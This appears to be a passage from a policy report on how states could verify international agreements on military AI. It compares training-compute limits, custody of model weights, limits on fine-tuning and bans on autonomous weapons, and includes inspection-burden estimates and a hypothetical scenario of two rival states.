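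States that want stronger rules could negotiate them outside the convention. SIPRI reports that the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, opened its own discussions in New York in 2025. Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines negotiated it outside the convention after the convention had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and if they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the armies best able to build them.

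Rules from the Geneva talks may not cover the ranking tool, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and here a commander approves each attack. Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision support tools to the existing talks, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They don't choose an option, but recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process. Adding these tools to the Geneva talks would close a loophole, since an army could otherwise avoid the rules by having an officer approve every suggestion without reading it. It would also make agreement harder, because far more armies already use such tools.

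A state that joined a binding agreement would have to include the new rules in its national weapons reviews, because Article 36 requires it to check new weapons against every rule of international law that applies to it. Lawand's guide recommends that the state also re-examine weapons it already owns. A nonbinding agreement would create no such duty, although Britain and Norway already tell their reviewers to consider how the law is likely to develop.

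## What would each approach require of international verification?

Governments usually keep their weapons reviews secret, so they can't reassure a rival. If two rivals agreed to limit military AI, each would want its own evidence that the other was complying. How hard that evidence would be to get depends on whether they agreed to limit the training of base models, control who holds the weights, restrict modifications, or ban certain military uses.

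### Four checks, and the weakest one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each state declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to check that the declarations are true, that the declared activities are allowed, that the declared data centres were used for nothing else, and that there are no undeclared large data centres.

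A government that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, and will pick the weakest. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 20% of hidden sites (both figures are invented). A careful government would build a hidden site, and the whole system would have about a 20% chance of catching the violation.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification to make each check harder to beat. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, it would escape all of them less than 2% of the time.

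That independence mostly disappears at a hidden site, where nobody has installed recording devices or sensors. Unless the chips themselves report their activity, only the three layers that depend on people remain. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Most verification research has the same limit, which matters much more for weapons than for the dangers the researchers mainly have in mind.

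### Limits on training

Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's scheme, every AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and stores a digital fingerprint of that copy. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer must then produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint, and inspectors can repeat parts of the training to check whether the record is genuine.

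Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If the run used a share *u* of all chips for *T* days, and each chip saves a copy *f* times a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

*q* = *u* × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

To have a probability *p* of finding at least one such chip, inspectors must examine

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

Shavit applies this to a run of 10²⁵ operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Over 30 days the run would occupy about 1,300 chips. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would need about a tenth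 as many inspectors.

The estimate is encouraging, but less so than it was in 2023. There are now about 20 million leading AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if the chips are as fast as Shavit assumed. More efficient training also requires more inspectors, because they have to detect smaller runs. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the number of inspectors needed would grow from the original 232 to about 2,100 after two years. The scheme also guarantees detection only of runs at least about twice the permitted size.

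The easier way to cheat is to train in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small such a site must be to be hard to find. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building its size. With 1,000 H100s, its cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

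Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, or 10²⁶ in about ten months. A government that found a data center of this size a few months after it opened could still stop a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but would probably be too late to stop one of 10²⁵.

Deliberate hiding makes the search less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the top of that range would be difficult. Roughly a million chips may have no traceable owner. Koopmanschap and Barten base their lower limit of 10,000 H100s for easy detection on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

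### Custody of weights

Under a custody agreement, inspectors would try to confirm that a model exists only in approved places. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) suggests keeping all copies at a few sites that are either cut off from outside networks or behind a boundary that records everything crossing it. Inspectors would examine the computers that hold the weights, their network connections, and everyone and everything entering or leaving the building.

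*Custody* works best for a model that few people use. A popular hosted model runs in many data centres at once, so inspectors might have to watch hundreds of buildings.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could later check whether the traffic matched the host's account of it. The recorder wouldn't need a processor that both sides trusted, which helps when neither trusts the other's chips. The method is under development and doesn't cover undeclared computers.

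Network monitoring might reveal an unusual transfer within hours, but it can't detect a copy carried out on a hard drive. Inspectors might never learn about that copy, because copying a model, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing.

Encryption could make a stolen copy useless. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would keep a model encrypted with keys from both governments, so that neither could run it elsewhere without the other's consent. The developer would have to use such hardware from the start of training, because a single unencrypted copy would defeat the arrangement. This approach might eventually protect a few very dangerous models, but it can't secure weights that a developer has already published.

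### Limits on modification

Inspectors enforcing a limit on modification would examine the original model, the added data and the altered model. They could use the same kind of training record that Shavit proposed for large runs. They would have far more runs to check, probably at least tens of thousands a year, since thousands of developers already modify models.

The difficulty is finding undeclared runs. The contractor's fine-tuning run from earlier would take one H100 about 30 hours. A chip that saves a copy once every ten days on average has about a 12% chance of saving one during that time, so even if inspectors examined every chip in the world, they would miss nearly nine out of ten such runs. Chips could save a copy every hour instead, but inspectors would still have to find the right chip. To have a 90% chance of picking it from 10 million, they would have to examine 9 million.

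Lower thresholds don't help much. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and the strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s. The contractor could stay below that threshold with 15 H100s, or with just one.

Harack and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely. They see two ways around this. One is to keep custody of the original model so that nobody can modify it elsewhere. The other is to build models that resist fine-tuning, ideally so strongly that altering one would cost as much as training it again. Early research has had some success, but nobody knows whether such a model would withstand a capable state's attempts to modify it.

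A simpler rule would allow monitored chips to run approved models and do nothing else. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that inspectors could check this by recomputing a sample of the model's answers. An altered model would give some different answers, so inspectors could notice the change without having seen the training run that produced it. Lui thinks this method deserves work but warns against relying on it alone, because checking training directly, though harder, would let some training continue. The rule would be an extremely blunt control on military AI, since it would stop hospitals and law firms from fine-tuning models on monitored chips, while the army could still use unmonitored ones.

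### Bans on military use

If states banned a type of weapon, inspectors would have to examine the weapons or records of their use. Harack and colleagues consider several ways a government could show that it was complying.

A government could let inspectors confirm that a drone's AI has no physical connection to the trigger. But a computer somewhere else could send the order to fire, so this would mainly restrict drones that have lost their radio link. The government could also show that the drone's computer is too weak to operate the drone without a human. Both methods expose the weapon's design, and nearly any detail could help an enemy find a way to defeat it.

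Another option is to approve a particular model and check that the drones have it installed, but the army could change the software after the inspectors leave. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because an army that could restore the approved software before the visit would pass however many drones the inspectors examined. Sampling would work only if the banned software were still installed. If 1% of an army's 10,000 drones carried it, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one by examining about 230. Hardware that permanently tied one model to one drone would prevent such changes, but it would also prevent ordinary updates, and it doesn't exist yet.

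The remaining option is to check how the army used its weapons. The drone would record each attack, and the army would immediately send the other side a fingerprint of the record, as a host could do with its daily logs. A neutral examiner would read the records later, perhaps after some years. This needs little new technology, but a fingerprint proves only that a record hasn't changed since the army took the fingerprint. The examiner would still need a way to tell whether the original record was true and complete.

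Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent even after five years of serious effort. They think rules on computations in data centres could go from unverifiable to verifiable in the same period. The gap has as much to do with secrecy as with technology, because inspecting a weapon would reveal military secrets that can be kept out of a data centre.

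### The inspection burden compared

The training figures in this table come from Shavit, and from Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite a 2023 estimate of the number of large data centres. The other entries are rough judgements.

| | Training limits | Custody of weights | Limits on modification | Bans on military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | Chips, training records, power use | Computers with copies, their outside connections | Added data, altered models | Weapons, command software, records of attacks |
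| How many | 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts; about 19,000 chips a month for a limit of 10²⁵ | A few sites for a secret model, perhaps hundreds for a popular one | Tens of thousands of runs a year or more | Thousands of weapons, plus headquarters |
| Secrets at risk | Training methods and data | Weights, security arrangements | Companies' and armies' private data | Weapon designs, military operations |
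| Easiest way to cheat | Build a hidden data centre | Carry out a copy | Use a few unmonitored chips | Change the software after a visit |
| Time to detection | About a month at declared sites, months or years at hidden ones | Hours on a monitored link, perhaps never for a copied drive | Days or weeks for a declared run, probably never for a hidden one | Usually after the weapon's use, if ever |

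Training limits look the easiest of the four to verify, because a large hidden data centre is easier to find than a copied drive, a few unmonitored chips or a change of software. But a ban on use comes closest to covering what states want to prevent, so states may learn the least about each other's weapons by verifying training limits.

### What inspectors could use now

The most mature methods are old ones, such as site visits, staff interviews, satellite imagery and intelligence gathering, which doesn't need anyone's permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive, and inspectors can't watch every site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also lists remote video tours of data centres as a relatively established method. The paper suggests that governments first use such tools to enforce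 export controls, which would be useful in itself and would show how well the tools might work under a treaty.

These methods can show that a building contains 10,000 chips, or that the chips are switched off. They are much worse at showing what the chips are calculating. An agreement today to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise. Better tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work.

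Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, where one state could check another's calculation without seeing its secrets. Both governments would inspect the centre's hardware and guard the site together. The state under inspection would send its encrypted model and records, and the other state would send its tests. Software that both had read would run the tests and release only a verdict, such as whether the model had passed. Each side could reserve the right to wipe the machines if the other tried to seize them.

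Some cases would need human judgement, which makes sensitive information harder to protect because an inspector's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be erased. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors who saw sensitive material might have to stay out of government and AI companies for some years afterwards. They also suggest that inspectors might have to live and work in isolation in extreme cases, but think this would rarely be workable.

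Parts of this technology exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to test a confidential way of evaluating models. Baker and colleagues cite the pilot as a real use of confidential computing, but expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing. A pilot between willing partners is also a much easier test than an inspection between rivals, either of whom might attack the equipment.

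The rest still needs to be developed. Shavit's logging software isn't standard on AI chips, and new security features would take years to reach most of the world's chips. Recording devices outside the chips could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years.

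Those estimates assume intense effort by governments, and the tools still weren't ready by December 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that the two countries need more research and testing to find arrangements both would accept. It suggests developing the tools in a way both sides can trust, which seems wise because neither government is likely to rely on equipment the other designed alone.

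### Twenty bad runs among ten thousand

Even if every developer declared its adaptation runs, inspectors would still have to identify the prohibited ones. Suppose there are 10,000 runs in a year, and 20 of them are prohibited military projects. An automatic test catches 90% of the prohibited runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 18 | 2 | 20 |
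| Permitted | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 flagged runs (3.5%) are prohibited. The test is fairly good, but permitted runs outnumber prohibited ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

About 22 inspectors could investigate all 517 cases in a year if each case took one inspector two weeks. The greater burden would fall on the 499 developers who had done nothing wrong and would have to show inspectors their private data. Some of them would be defence contractors with permitted projects, whose governments might refuse access. Inspectors couldn't distinguish those refusals from ones meant to hide a violation. A government caught in a real violation could also point out that 96% of earlier alarms had been false.

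A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 16 of the 18 prohibited runs and clear all but 25 of the 499 permitted ones, so about 40% of the runs still flagged would be prohibited. But two tests of the same data would probably make similar mistakes. For example, both might classify a city's aerial photographs of traffic as military. Visiting the customer would probably help more than running another automatic test.

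Baker and colleagues recommend responding to unclear evidence in stages. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular case, and only later ask a state to pause some of its computers. This would keep most false alarms from becoming diplomatic crises, but it would also give a state that was cheating time to remove the evidence.

Very large training runs are easier to check because there are so few. If there were 50 in a year and one broke the rules, the same test would usually raise three or four alarms, and inspectors could examine all 50 runs anyway. This is probably the best practical argument for upstream verification. The 10,000 runs in the example are also only the declared ones, and the test can't flag a run that inspectors don't know about.

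### Two rivals and a shipping container

Imagine that two rival states, Northland and Southland, ban drones that choose and attack people without an officer's approval. Southland's army decides to build some anyway. It downloads an open-weight model the size of GLM-5.3 and puts 100 H100s in a container behind an army hospital.

A hundred chips are more than enough, since they could fine-tune a 320-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in under an hour and a half. The rest of the time, the army would use them to test the model in simulated battles and to train a smaller version that fits on a drone. The container would draw about 0.1 megawatts, as much as many ordinary businesses, and its cooling units would look like the ones on the hospital.

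If the two states had agreed only to limit training, Northland's inspectors would visit Southland's large data centres, examine the chips and correctly report no violations, because a developer in another country did the expensive training before the project began. Tracking chips from the factory might show that 100 were missing, but only if the tracking had started before Southland bought them.

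A custody agreement would reveal even less. The model's weights are public, so there is no list of approved locations for them. If Southland had needed a closed model, it would have had to steal or buy a copy, and monitored links might have recorded the transfer.

A limit on modification would make the work in the container illegal, but inspectors would learn of it only if Southland declared it or somebody told them. Detection would be more likely if Southland had rented monitored chips instead of buying its own, because the cloud company might have recognised the customer or saved part of the altered model.

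The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on the size of the project. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 30 would have a 26% chance of exposure that year, while a team of 1,000 would almost certainly have an informer. The 1% is invented, and soldiers chosen for their loyalty might be much less likely to talk. Adapting a leading model doesn't take a large organisation, as training one does, so whistleblowers are less useful for detecting adaptation, which is also where the other methods are weakest.

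Under a ban on use, Northland's inspectors could at least ask to see the drones, but Southland could show them software that waits for an officer's approval and replace it after they leave. Flight tests might reveal a violation, because drones have to fly outdoors, where intelligence agencies can watch them. Northland might also recover a wreck after an attack and find a powerful computer and no working radio. This would suggest that the drone had chosen its own target, but Southland could answer that an officer had approved the target before take-off. The clearest evidence would come from the software, if it survived the crash.

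So Northland could know a great deal about Southland's largest data centres and almost nothing about the container. Southland would be in the same position with Northland. Each would then have a reason to start a secret programme in case the other already had one, even if both preferred the ban.

If Southland instead wanted to search all of Northland's software for flaws before anyone else found them, it would need thousands of chips in a large data centre, and perhaps a better model than any open one. Inspectors who missed the container would have a good chance of finding the data centre.

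### Combining the methods

States could combine several kinds of verification so that they could detect cheating on one rule while checking another. For example, they could monitor large training sites, audit the companies that host closed models, and declare their weapons reviews to each other. A declaration would list each AI system that an army had reviewed, with its underlying model and the conditions on its use.

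| Combination | What becomes harder | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training sites and audited hosting | Training a leading model in secret, or using a foreign company's model under a false name | Open models, and closed ones on classified networks |
| Training sites and declared reviews | Training a leading model in secret, or openly fielding a banned weapon | Undeclared weapons built on open or hosted models |
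| Audited hosting and declared reviews | Hiding a hosted model inside a declared system | Secret training, and open models in undeclared weapons |
| All three | All of the above | An open model, adapted at a small site, in an undeclared weapon |

The main benefit of combining them is cross-checking. If an auditor found that an army's account had sent a host thousands of requests about targets, but the army had declared no targeting system, inspectors would know where to ask questions. An auditor who had never seen the declaration might not notice the discrepancy.

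Audited hosting is the furthest along. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January. An arrangement between American companies and their government won't reassure China, but it could still show how much auditors can learn without taking the company's secrets with them. Negotiators would need to know this before designing an international version.

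Even together, the three measures would miss the container. States could narrow that gap by tracking every new AI chip from the factory and by allowing *challenge inspections*, in which one state can demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. Tracking would gradually reduce the supply of unknown chips, though a hundred would remain easy to hide for years. A state would need some initial suspicion to demand an inspection, and armies would resist opening their bases to a rival based on a rumour.

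Governments could also agree to ban publishing the weights of models above a set level of ability. The ban would be unusually easy to verify because anyone can find and test a published model, though an anonymous leak would still be hard to trace to a government. It would sacrifice many of the benefits of open models, and it wouldn't affect what Southland has already downloaded. But Southland would have to get its next model from a source that inspectors had at least a chance of detecting.
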